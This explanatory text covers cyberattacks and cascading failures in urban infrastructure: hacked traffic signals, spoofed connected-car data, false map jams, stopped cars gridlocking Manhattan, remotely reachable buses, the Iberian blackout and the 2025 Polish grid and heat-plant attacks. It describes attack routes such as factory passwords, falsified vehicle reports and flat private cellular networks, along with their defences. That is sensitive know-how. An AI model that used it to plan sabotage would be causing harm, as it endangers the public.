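In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) tested a single wireless network of just under 100 traffic signals in Michigan, with permission from the road agency that ran it. The network had no encryption and still used factory passwords. Anyone who got in at one point could send commands to every junction. The researchers did this at a real junction and changed its lights.

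Ghena and colleagues could not give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Between the controller and the lights is a malfunction management unit, a circuit board with the permitted combinations physically wired into it. If the controller orders two conflicting greens, or too short a yellow, the unit overrides it and typically sets the lights flashing. Nobody can change that wiring over a network. Engineers designed the unit to catch ordinary faults, and it works against attackers only because it is completely separate from the software. The researchers mention another system they had studied in which software could override the safety controls.

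The unit allows any safe combination of lights, including red in every direction. An attacker can also trigger it, and somebody must then visit the junction to reset it, so signals could fail faster than technicians could restore them. Staff would soon notice and could disconnect the junctions from the network. Slightly worse timings would be harder to spot but would do less harm. Boston once calculated that better timings at 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year, or about $55 a day per junction, though an attacker could presumably make the timings much worse than Boston's were.

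The study covered a single agency, but Ghena and colleagues expected similar weaknesses elsewhere because another researcher had found them in a different manufacturer's equipment. MIT Technology Review (2014) reported that more than 40 states used networked signals of this kind. The controllers' manufacturer replied that it had followed the industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security". Within the month, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued a *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) telling transport departments about the study and about known ways to strengthen the link between control centres and roadside equipment.

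### One car that reports a false position

Some newer signal systems also use cars' broadcasts of their own position and speed. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, examined one sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Its software looks for the sequence of green lights with the least total delay, and it cut delay by 26.6 per cent in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

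Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls one car and can falsify only the position and speed it reports, which is another case of false data injection. Each message carries a valid digital signature, which proves which car sent it but not that the position is true.

In simulations, the false reports raised total delay by up to 68.1 per cent. Without an attack, the system cuts delay by 26.6 per cent, so an attack with the largest effect would leave delay 23.4 per cent higher than if the city had never installed the system. In a simulation of a real junction, based on an hour of traffic that the researchers had filmed, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the lanes beside it. While the jam lasted, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a half-minute trip.

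One car among a hundred or more had too much influence because the roadside computers were too slow to plan far ahead. The designers had therefore shortened the calculation, and the short version depended too heavily on the last car to arrive. Faster computers would fix that, but not a second weakness, which lasts until about 95 per cent of cars broadcast their positions. Until then, the software has to estimate where the cars that don't broadcast are, partly from the attacker's reports.

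Chen and colleagues used an estimate that this period could last thirty years. They recommended sturdier algorithms, faster roadside computers, and checking the cars' data against sensors that the road agency controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues later worked on such checks in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. The checks do the same job as a second water-level sensor in the water tower. The attack jams only the junction near the car, so an attacker would need a car at every important junction, or a way to hijack other people's cars, to jam a city this way.

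### False traffic on maps

Navigation apps estimate the speed of traffic largely from the phones of people on the road. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. In 2016 computer scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already created false jams on the navigation app Waze with software that imitated many drivers, which showed that an attacker does not need real phones.

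A false jam on a navigation app's map diverts some drivers from a clear street without blocking it. The harm depends on where they go instead. If many of them turn into the same narrow side streets, they may cause a real jam there, but the app then detects it from their phones' data and begins to send drivers elsewhere. Falsifying the map therefore seems better suited to steering traffic around a neighbourhood than to stopping it.

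### How stopped cars break up a street network

Correcting a map can't remove a car that has stopped in the road. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) estimated how many stopped cars it would take to split Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts. They used percolation theory, which also describes how a worm can spread through a city once separate clusters of household lamps join up. A street network fails in the opposite way, when one large cluster breaks into smaller ones.

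On a road with two lanes in the same direction, drivers can get round one stopped car unless another has stopped almost beside it. Vivek and colleagues treat the road as blocked if the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car can't weave between them. If six cars stop at random places in each lane of a one-kilometre road, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, each with a 2.8 per cent chance of being close enough to block the road. The chance that no pair blocks it is about 0.972³⁶, or 36 per cent, so the road is blocked 64 per cent of the time.

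The chance of a blockage falls to 22 per cent with three stopped cars in each lane, which form nine pairs, and rises to 98 per cent with twelve, which form 144. This formula closely matched the researchers' traffic simulations, and it also matched the recorded positions of American drivers.

When a few of a city's streets are blocked, drivers can take detours. As the share of blocked streets rises, those detours run out over a fairly narrow range. On an endless square grid with street sections blocked at random, a connected network extends across the grid until exactly half the sections are blocked. Beyond that, only disconnected patches remain. Because Manhattan's streets do not form such a grid, Vivek and colleagues used its actual street map and blocked each street at random, with a probability that depended on its length and number of lanes.

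| Stopped cars per kilometre of lane | Result in the Manhattan model |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Small areas are cut off, but drivers can reach nearly all emergency services from anywhere |
| About 13 | The network splits into pieces of similar size |
| More than about 20 | Almost every street is blocked |
| More than about 30 | Drivers can reach a hospital only if they are already at its junction |

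Thirteen stopped cars per kilometre of lane is about 10 per cent of the cars that would fit on the streets bumper to bumper, or 30 per cent of those in moderate daytime traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stopping 20 per cent of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stopping 10 per cent would badly delay emergency vehicles. A smaller attack could still paralyse one neighbourhood. In one run of the model, 2,500 stopped cars blocked more than 70 per cent of the roads just south of Central Park, although Manhattan as a whole stayed well connected.

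Jesse Silverberg, one of the researchers, admitted to Jessica Thomas, an editor at the American Physical Society, that stopping 30 per cent of the cars would be very difficult. It is conceivable because a few companies make so many of them. The four largest manufacturers each account for around 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, if every car from one of them stopped at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be more than 40 per cent. If every car from two of them stopped, it would be more than 95 per cent.

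Vivek and colleagues propose dividing the cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks of equal size, a break-in at one would reach 5 per cent of connected cars, and the chance of splitting the city would be below 10 per cent. Even if every car were connected and the streets were full, the break-in would stop only about seven cars per kilometre of lane, roughly half the threshold. The networks would also need different software and suppliers, because an attacker could use a shared flaw to break into all 20. A manufacturer would have to split up its update system too, since it can reach the whole fleet whichever network carries the messages.

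### What the Manhattan model leaves out

In the model, all the hacked cars stop at the same moment, exactly where they are. A malicious update might reach them over several hours, or take effect while they are parked, and a parked car that won't start doesn't block traffic. Some drivers whose cars lost power while moving could coast to the kerb. An attacker would need live control of the cars, as well as access to them, to come close to the model's result.

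The model also describes only the first moments, leaving out tow trucks and people pushing cars aside, although moving one car a few metres may be enough to reopen a street. It is uncertain how much clearing cars would help. Tow trucks need open streets too, and Vivek and colleagues found that New York has at most about 30 accidents at any one time, so its recovery services have never had to deal with thousands of stopped cars.

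Other omissions make the model overestimate how many cars an attacker would need to stop. It stops cars at random, but an attacker who could choose which cars to stop might need far fewer, for instance by targeting those approaching bridges and tunnels. It also ignores queues that spill from blocked streets into open ones. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told Georgia Tech that including such effects would probably lower the number of cars considerably. He and his colleagues stressed that they were not cybersecurity experts and were not estimating how likely such an attack was.

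In 2020 there may have been too few connected cars to stop a city's traffic. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) puts the share of American vehicles that could connect to the internet at about 20 per cent. If Manhattan had the same share, an attacker would have had to stop every connected car there to freeze traffic at rush hour. Such an attack becomes easier each year as connected cars replace older ones.

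### Remote access to cars and buses

Vivek and colleagues cite as one precedent a 2015 demonstration in which hackers remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with a journalist inside. More recent evidence comes from buses, which matter because one operator may run hundreds from the same manufacturer.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, drove two electric buses into a disused mine to test them away from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a new Chinese bus from Yutong could receive software updates remotely, while a three-year-old Dutch bus from VDL could not. Yutong could access the system that controls its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection.

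Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses from China and said that software could not manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This does not fully answer Ruter's concern, which was about the power supply. But Ruter described what the access might allow and did not report stopping a bus remotely.

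The Yutong bus was also easy to protect because all outside communication with its critical systems passed through one connection. Ruter could cut that connection, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. Ruter expects protection to become harder as manufacturers add driver assistance and integrate a bus's systems more closely.

In August 2026, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were Chinese-made, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Disabling them all at rush hour would strand many passengers, and a bus is harder to push aside than a car. But 305 vehicles spread over a whole region are far fewer than the 2,500 that left most of Manhattan's streets connected. Losing the buses in an emergency may be a larger worry than blocked streets. Norway's transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, says the country needs buses for civilian and military purposes in a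 crisis or war, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). His ministry has proposed letting public buyers make exceptions to the zero-emission rule for buses when security requires it.

Other countries have reached milder conclusions on less evidence. A British inquiry agreed in January 2026 that disabling buses remotely was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, but in May the transport secretary described the risk as managed. England has about 600 Yutong buses, 2 per cent of the total, and they receive updates in garages rather than remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026).

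In mid-September 2026 Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, released a review by the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. The review therefore leaves open whether all connected buses are safe or all are vulnerable. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reported on 27 September, in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, that many electric buses on Danish roads can be disabled through their internet connections and that Movia plans to tighten its security.

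### Attacks on real traffic

Cities have suffered small attacks on their traffic. In 2006, during a labour dispute, two of Los Angeles's own traffic engineers tampered with the signals at four busy junctions. In September 2022, attackers used the Yandex Taxi app to send dozens of Moscow taxis to the same area, causing a jam. Neither attack came close to stopping traffic across the whole city.

Vivek and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a large-scale hack of vehicles had no precedent. Fortune (2025) reported that Danish authorities had not told Movia of any case of a bus being deactivated by someone, and Ruter had not reported one either. However, a power cut in San Francisco made robotaxis stop in the road together, with no attacker involved.

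## How does a failure in one service spread to others?

Robotaxis in San Francisco stopped after a fire at an electrical substation put out the traffic lights. Failures often spread from the electricity supply in this way because almost every other service needs it. How far they spread depends largely on how long backup batteries and generators last. In Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years, parts of the phone network and most of the internet's core equipment kept working, although a well-known mathematical model predicts the sudden, complete collapse of two networks that depend on each other.

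### Four kinds of interdependence

A 2001 paper by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, quoted by Penn State World Campus, distinguishes four kinds of interdependence, including physical and cyber. Two services are physically interdependent if each needs a material the other produces. For example, a waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, and a power station may need the waterworks' water for cooling. A service has a cyber interdependency if it needs information sent over a network. The operator of the small town's water tower can't see the water level when the phone network is down.

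Geographic interdependency arises when services share a location. Rinaldi and his co-authors describe a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable beneath it. If the bridge collapses, the city loses the road, the power line and the data link, although none of the three needs the others to work. Logical interdependency covers all other links between services, often through people's decisions. Their example is cheap petrol, which fills the highways with summer holidaymakers. In a city, closing the metro may jam the roads because passengers switch to cars.

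As the bridge shows, "interdependent" has a looser meaning here than usual. It usually means that each service needs the other. A city that recorded only which service supplies which would miss the bridge. Two services can also be linked in several ways. A phone mast needs electricity from the grid (a physical link), and the grid's engineers need phones to coordinate repairs (a cyber link).

Dependence between two services is rarely equally strong in both directions. After a large failure, the recovery of other services depends mostly on the power grid. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) reports that water systems relied on the return of power for 89 per cent of their recovery, telecommunications for 93 per cent and hospital systems for 77 per cent.

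### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models how failures spread between two networks that depend completely on each other. The networks can represent power stations joined by lines and computers joined by data links. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs that station's electricity. The links within each network are random, and k is the average number of links per node.

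In the model, a node works only while it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. An undamaged power station that loses its connection to the main grid therefore counts as failed, and so does its computer.

Suppose k is 4 and an accident destroys half the power stations at random, together with their computers. For very large networks, the equations give the following sequence:

1. Some of the surviving power stations no longer have a route to the main cluster. They stop, which leaves 40 per cent of the original stations working.
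2. Their computers stop too. The data network has different links, so it breaks up in different places, and only 25 per cent of the computers remain in its main cluster.
3. The power stations that relied on the newly isolated computers stop, and the grid breaks up further. About 13 per cent of the stations still work.
4. The remaining computers can no longer form a large cluster, and both networks fail completely.

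A single network with the same damage would have stopped losing nodes after the first step, with 40 per cent still working.

The threshold for a single network follows the same rule as a self-sustaining infection. If a share p of the nodes survives, each survivor has an average of k × p surviving neighbours, and a large cluster exists only if that number is above 1. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ k, or 25 per cent when k = 4. For the dependent pair, Buldyrev and colleagues calculate a threshold of about 2.46 ÷ k, or 61 per cent. Random damage therefore has to destroy 75 per cent of a single network to break it up completely, but only 39 per cent of the pair.

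| Nodes left after the first damage | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 76 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 65 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 65 per cent | 59 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 53 per cent | None |
| 50 per cent | 40 per cent | None |
| 25 per cent | None | None |

As damage increases, a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while a pair of interdependent networks collapses abruptly, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). At the pair's threshold, the share of nodes still working falls from 31 per cent to zero. An operator who had seen the pair survive losing 30 and then 35 per cent of its nodes would have little reason to expect that losing 40 per cent would destroy it.

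Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few nodes that have many links, make coupled networks more vulnerable to random damage. Hubs have the opposite effect in a single network because they hold the rest together. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. With the same average number of links, a pair of networks with hubs therefore collapses after less damage than a pair without them.

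### What the model leaves out

Every node in the model stops as soon as its partner does, but a real phone mast has a battery, a hospital has a generator, and a power station can often keep running for a while without a phone line. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up by the same researchers, also covers networks that depend on each other only in part. If few enough nodes need the other network, losses become gradual again instead of ending in a sudden collapse. The model also doesn't include time, so a ten-minute power cut, which a battery would cover, has the same effect as a ten-hour one.

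A second objection is that judging a power grid only by its map of connections can be misleading. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) reached this conclusion in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* after measuring the vulnerability of power networks in three ways. Two used only the map, measuring the typical length of a path between nodes and the loss of connections. The third simulated a cascade and measured the size of the blackout. When a line fails, the power it carried may overload another line far away that the map gives no reason to suspect.

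Simple models of cascading failure can understate the danger. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014, final version 2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues compared a simple model, in which failures spread through the network like a contagion, with a more realistic simulation of a power grid. The simulated grid was much more vulnerable. But when they coupled the grid to a communication network, they found that more coupling could reduce the risk, because operators can use the communication links to notice a cascade and correct it.

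This finding is compatible with the earlier model. If a power station shuts down whenever it loses its computer, each new link is another way for it to fail. But if the station can carry on at its last setting, the link is useful while it works and does little harm when it fails. Engineers can choose between these designs, so how connected a city is tells us little about its danger unless we also know what each machine does when its connection fails.

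Links between neighbouring power grids have a similar trade-off. In a simulation described in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), adding some links cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 per cent, because the neighbour could absorb extra load. With too many links, failures spreading from the neighbour outweighed this benefit.

*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) warns against relying on the map alone, because power and communication failures also spread through the way the services operate. The 61 per cent threshold is therefore not a forecast for a real city.

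### How the Iberian grid collapsed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. A panel of 49 experts published the final official report in March 2026. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

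Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place within a grid, and equipment disconnects itself if the voltage gets too high. Power plants can help hold it down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* retells the sequence from the panel's report. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Shortly after 12:32, some large wind and solar plants reduced their output. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it, and the voltage rose further.

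At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost 928 megawatts in several provinces. Each loss removed more of the plants that had been holding the voltage down. The Spanish and Portuguese grids then fell out of sync with the rest of Europe's, and at 12:33:24 they lost their last link to France.

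The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that voltage, which left almost no safety margin. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules permitted. Operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand, and only about 58 per cent of its capacity was connected at 12:32. Rooftop solar systems, most of which the grid companies could neither monitor nor control, also switched themselves off. As with a shared flaw, many small devices responded to the same voltage in the same harmful way.

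Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that more inertia wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid either.

The grid lost roughly 2.5 gigawatts before it fell out of step. That is less than continental Europe's 3-gigawatt reserve, and about as much as the grid lost when French nuclear plants stopped in 2023, with little effect on frequency. An attacker could therefore cause a blackout with a smaller loss than the reserve figures suggest, if the loss happened where the voltage was already hard to control. But the other weaknesses would have to be present at the same moment, and on most days the same loss would probably have caused no blackout.

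Spain's government had set up a separate working group on digital systems and cybersecurity, according to its *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025). The European panel did not identify an attack as one of the causes.

Abnormal voltages during the blackout stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while frequency disturbances spread across the continental grid, according to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026). Those frequency disturbances did little harm, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports brief disruptions in a small part of south-west France and no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. The lines to France had disconnected automatically, which isolated the Iberian grid but kept the collapse from crossing the border.

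### From the grid to phones, trains and water

Mobile phones lost service in stages. In Spain, small sites with little battery power began to fail within 30 minutes, and in some regions more than half of users had no signal at the worst point, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* quotes the analyst Luke Kehoe, who found that the disruption peaked in mid-afternoon as the batteries ran down.

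Telecoms companies fared very differently in the same blackout. The Portuguese operator MEO had invested heavily in batteries and spare equipment and kept large parts of its network running. More than 90 per cent of another operator's subscribers lost service for over 24 hours, longer than the blackout lasted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025). Portugal's telecoms regulator found that people could seldom reach the emergency number, 112, from fixed lines, though calls still got through wherever at least one mobile network worked, as Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reports.

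The core of the internet held up better. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33 to 70 per cent within minutes and then settled at its usual night-time level. Millions of users were offline, but the exchange points' equipment kept running on batteries and generators. Hours later, the diesel generators at one large data centre began to fail, and this partial failure disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout had.

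Trains and traffic lights have no comparable reserve and stopped at once. About 35,000 passengers needed rescue from trains and metro lines. Hospitals mostly kept running on generator power. At least eight deaths may be linked to the blackout, including some from generator fumes.

The blackout's effect on the water supply depended on how water reached the tap. The Portuguese energy agency ADENE (2025) advised people to use less water during a blackout, especially in buildings with electric pumps. A block of flats may lose pressure as soon as its pump stops, while a town with two days' supply in a tower, like Braham, could still have water throughout a blackout of this length.

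Phone failures slowed the restoration of the grid. Power Magazine reports that voice communications broke down at distribution companies and power plants, although the main grid operators' own systems kept running. Engineers restarted some areas from power stations that can start without outside electricity, and others through the lines from France and Morocco. Several of the local restarts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring regions. Portugal had its whole grid back after about 12 hours and Spain after nearly 16. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that it had restored 99.95 per cent of demand by 7:00 the next morning.

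The power cut disabled phones, and the loss of phones delayed the return of power, as in the loop in the Buldyrev model. This lengthened the blackout but did not enlarge it. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, considers the recovery quite rapid. An attacker who also hindered the repairs could do much more damage, because more batteries and fuel tanks run out with each extra hour.

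### How far a deliberate power failure might reach

Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, estimated how power failures would affect the internet across most of Europe. They mapped 20,085 high-voltage substations and 552 buildings that house 275 internet exchange points. Information about which substation supplies a building is usually private, so they assumed that each building draws power from one of the three nearest. In the Netherlands, where network companies publish this information, the assumption was correct for 58 of 61 buildings. An exchange point may occupy several buildings, and a building may house several exchange points, so they counted each exchange point once for every building it occupies, for a total of 1,394 "presences".

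In their simulation, an attacker who disabled ten substations could take 167 of these presences offline, or about 12 per cent. Losing the most central 5 per cent of substations directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of the presences, but this rose to between 9 and 52 per cent once the damage had split the grid into separate islands. The range is wide because an island may keep its power, as happened when the European grid split in 2006, or collapse, as Italy did in 2003 and Iberia in 2025.

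Even then, an exchange point that loses grid power can keep running on generators. The industry standard calls for 12 hours of fuel. In Spain's 16-hour blackout, a building with that much fuel would have run out four hours before power returned, unless someone delivered more. Generators can also fail, as they did at the Iberian data centre.

A backup site also helps little if it depends on the same grid. When Shreedhar and colleagues withdrew test addresses from real internet sites, most of the traffic moved to nearby sites. When they simulated a power failure in four metropolitan areas at the same time, between 7 and 40 per cent of the monitored addresses in each area switched first to another of the four, which had also lost power.

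### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at one substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Fortune (2025) reports that driverless Waymo taxis stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. The outage also closed shops and disrupted public transport, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

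Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Friedman (2025), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, the company said that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions. Testing a car at one dark junction would therefore not have revealed how the fleet would behave when hundreds went dark together. The cars also all ran the same software, unlike the human drivers who faced the same dead lights.

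An attacker who cut the power could therefore disable some of a city's cars without hacking any of them. The damage would probably be smaller than in the Manhattan simulations. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco, and Manhattan as a whole stayed well connected in the simulations even with 2,500 cars stopped. But the simulations placed stopped cars at random, while the Waymo cars stopped at junctions, where one vehicle can block several streams of traffic.

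The power cut stayed local, and about two-thirds of the utility's customers in the city kept their electricity. Waymo could suspend its whole service because it ran all the cars. It did so on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*. Thousands of customers were still without power on Monday. LexisNexis' *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* describes concern about how such fleets would cope with an earthquake or a flood, when ambulances and repair crews would need the same junctions.

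## What happened when attackers reached dozens of sites at once?

The San Francisco fire cut power to 130,000 customers by damaging a single substation. In the eight months that followed, attackers twice reached dozens of sites at about the same time but caused far less disruption. At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators but kept generating electricity. In Minnesota, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems. In the best-documented case, one small town relied on its water tower for a few hours.

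### Poland's wind and solar farms

A large wind or solar farm feeds power into the grid through a normally unstaffed substation, which the local grid company monitors and can send commands to remotely. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and a cold spell, attackers damaged the controllers that handle this communication. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

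The grid companies could no longer see or control the farms, but the turbines and panels did not need the damaged controllers to run. The small town's water tower would also keep working if its link to the operator dropped. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. In two cases they also disabled protective relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults, so a fault while the relays were disabled might have done more damage than the attack itself.

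Weak logins explain much of how so few people could reach so many substations. Every farm had an internet gateway that accepted a password without a second proof of identity. Companies in this industry commonly reuse the same accounts at many sites, according to CERT Polska, so one stolen login could have opened many gateways. This is an inference, because the attackers erased records by resetting every gateway that investigators examined. Some of the gateways had also run for long periods with known software flaws.

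The evidence about factory passwords is firmer. The attackers used factory logins on several makes of equipment behind the gateways. At some farms they also erased files on the computer that displays the substation's state, using a password the installer had never changed. At other farms, where that computer had a different password, the attackers tried and failed to break the password and left the computer undamaged.

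A program seems to have done at least part of the damage. It went through the devices at a substation in the numerical order of their network addresses, and if it failed on one, it did not try the later ones in that part of the network. A person would probably have skipped that device and continued. One well-protected device may therefore have saved several others.

The damage also stayed at the farms. Polish grid companies typically require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial link that carries only control messages. CERT Polska thinks this made it less likely that an intruder could use a farm to break into a grid company's network.

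### How close was a blackout?

A senior Polish minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. But CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable in that day's conditions even if all 30 farms had stopped.

The security company Dragos estimates that about 1.2 gigawatts of power was at risk, two-fifths of continental Europe's 3-gigawatt reserve. If that figure is the farms' full capacity, they were probably producing less, since solar panels generate little power in late December. But the Iberian blackout showed that a loss smaller than the reserve can bring down a grid that is already unstable.

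The official alarm makes more sense if officials were worried about heating. On the same day, attackers tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country's defences had prevented those customers from losing heat, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Intruders had been in the plant's network between March and July, looking mainly at its industrial control systems, and again late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people both times.

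On 29 December the attackers released a program that overwrites files. Security software on the plant's computers detected it altering decoy files and halted it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly different version, which also failed. They were targeting the plant's data, so even a complete success might not have stopped the boilers, at least not immediately.

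### The second heat plant

Another attack in Poland that morning stayed hidden for months. At about seven o'clock, a steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of some 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and it reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of the others that day. Its investigation took more than three months, and it published the results in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

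The attackers reached the heat plant from a wind farm they had already broken into. Grid companies exchange messages with wind farms and power plants over private cellular networks, which the industry tends to trust because they are separate from the public internet. This network let any device on it contact any other, so the attackers could reach a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory login. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, the two sites had no direct relationship apart from the shared network.

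CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It asked other organisations about their private networks and found that the same setting is common in Poland, and it believes the setting is widespread abroad. The rule about serial links protected the grid company's own systems but not the heat plant, because no rule covered the management side of the cellular routers. The heat plant's managers depended on a setting that the grid company controlled, because the grid company ran the network.

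The attackers spent 11 days in the private network and the plant before they did any damage. They began at about 5:30 in the morning on 29 December, stopping three controllers and setting new passwords so that staff could not restart them. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders stayed in the network until after ten. The staff wiped the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and nobody lost heat or electricity.

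Wiping the controllers also erased their records, and the attackers destroyed other records before leaving. Investigators could still reconstruct the attackers' route because the cellular router at the wind farm ran old software that happened to keep its log through a reset. If this attack had come on an ordinary day, it would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error. Any count of successful attacks on industrial plants is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

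### Two Russian suspects

Investigators quickly blamed Russia but disagreed about which Russian group was responsible. In January, the security company ESET blamed a group known as Sandworm (Miller, 2026, *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*). Sandworm was linked to one of the Ukrainian blackouts ten years earlier, and the United States has attributed the group to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Dragos also named Sandworm.

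CERT Polska attributed the attack to a different group, best known as Dragonfly. An FBI alert links that group to Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, according to WTOP.

The two sides relied on different evidence. ESET examined the malware and saw a resemblance to earlier Sandworm programs. CERT Polska also saw the resemblance but judged it too slight to identify the attackers. It gave more weight to the hijacked servers and routers they had used, which largely matched those that Dragonfly uses. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive alone, because a programmer can imitate another group's methods and two agencies of one state could share hijacked machines. CERT Polska did not rule out that Sandworm took part. A third program, which the attackers used that day against a manufacturing company, did not help identify them, because a language model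 had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive style.

On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 and imposed sanctions on more than 30 people and organisations across Russia's wider hacking scene. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied such operations. Governments may have secret intelligence that supports CERT Polska's view, but they have published little of it. CERT Polska's August analysis does not say who attacked the second heat plant. A separate attacker seems unlikely, since the intruders came through one of the farms attacked that day and disabled network equipment in the same way.

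Poland should expect different things depending on which agency carried out the attack. Sandworm has a history of sabotage, while Dragonfly had long shown interest in energy companies but was not publicly known to have destroyed anything before this attack. If CERT Polska is right that Dragonfly was responsible, the group has moved from surveillance to sabotage, and other companies that have found it in their networks have reason to worry.

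### American water systems, July 2026

The European Union also accused Center 16 of trying to sabotage Polish water treatment. In the United States, water became the main target. On 26 and 27 July 2026, a "coordinated cyberattack" hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state's IT agency, quoted in *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (Vicens, 2026).

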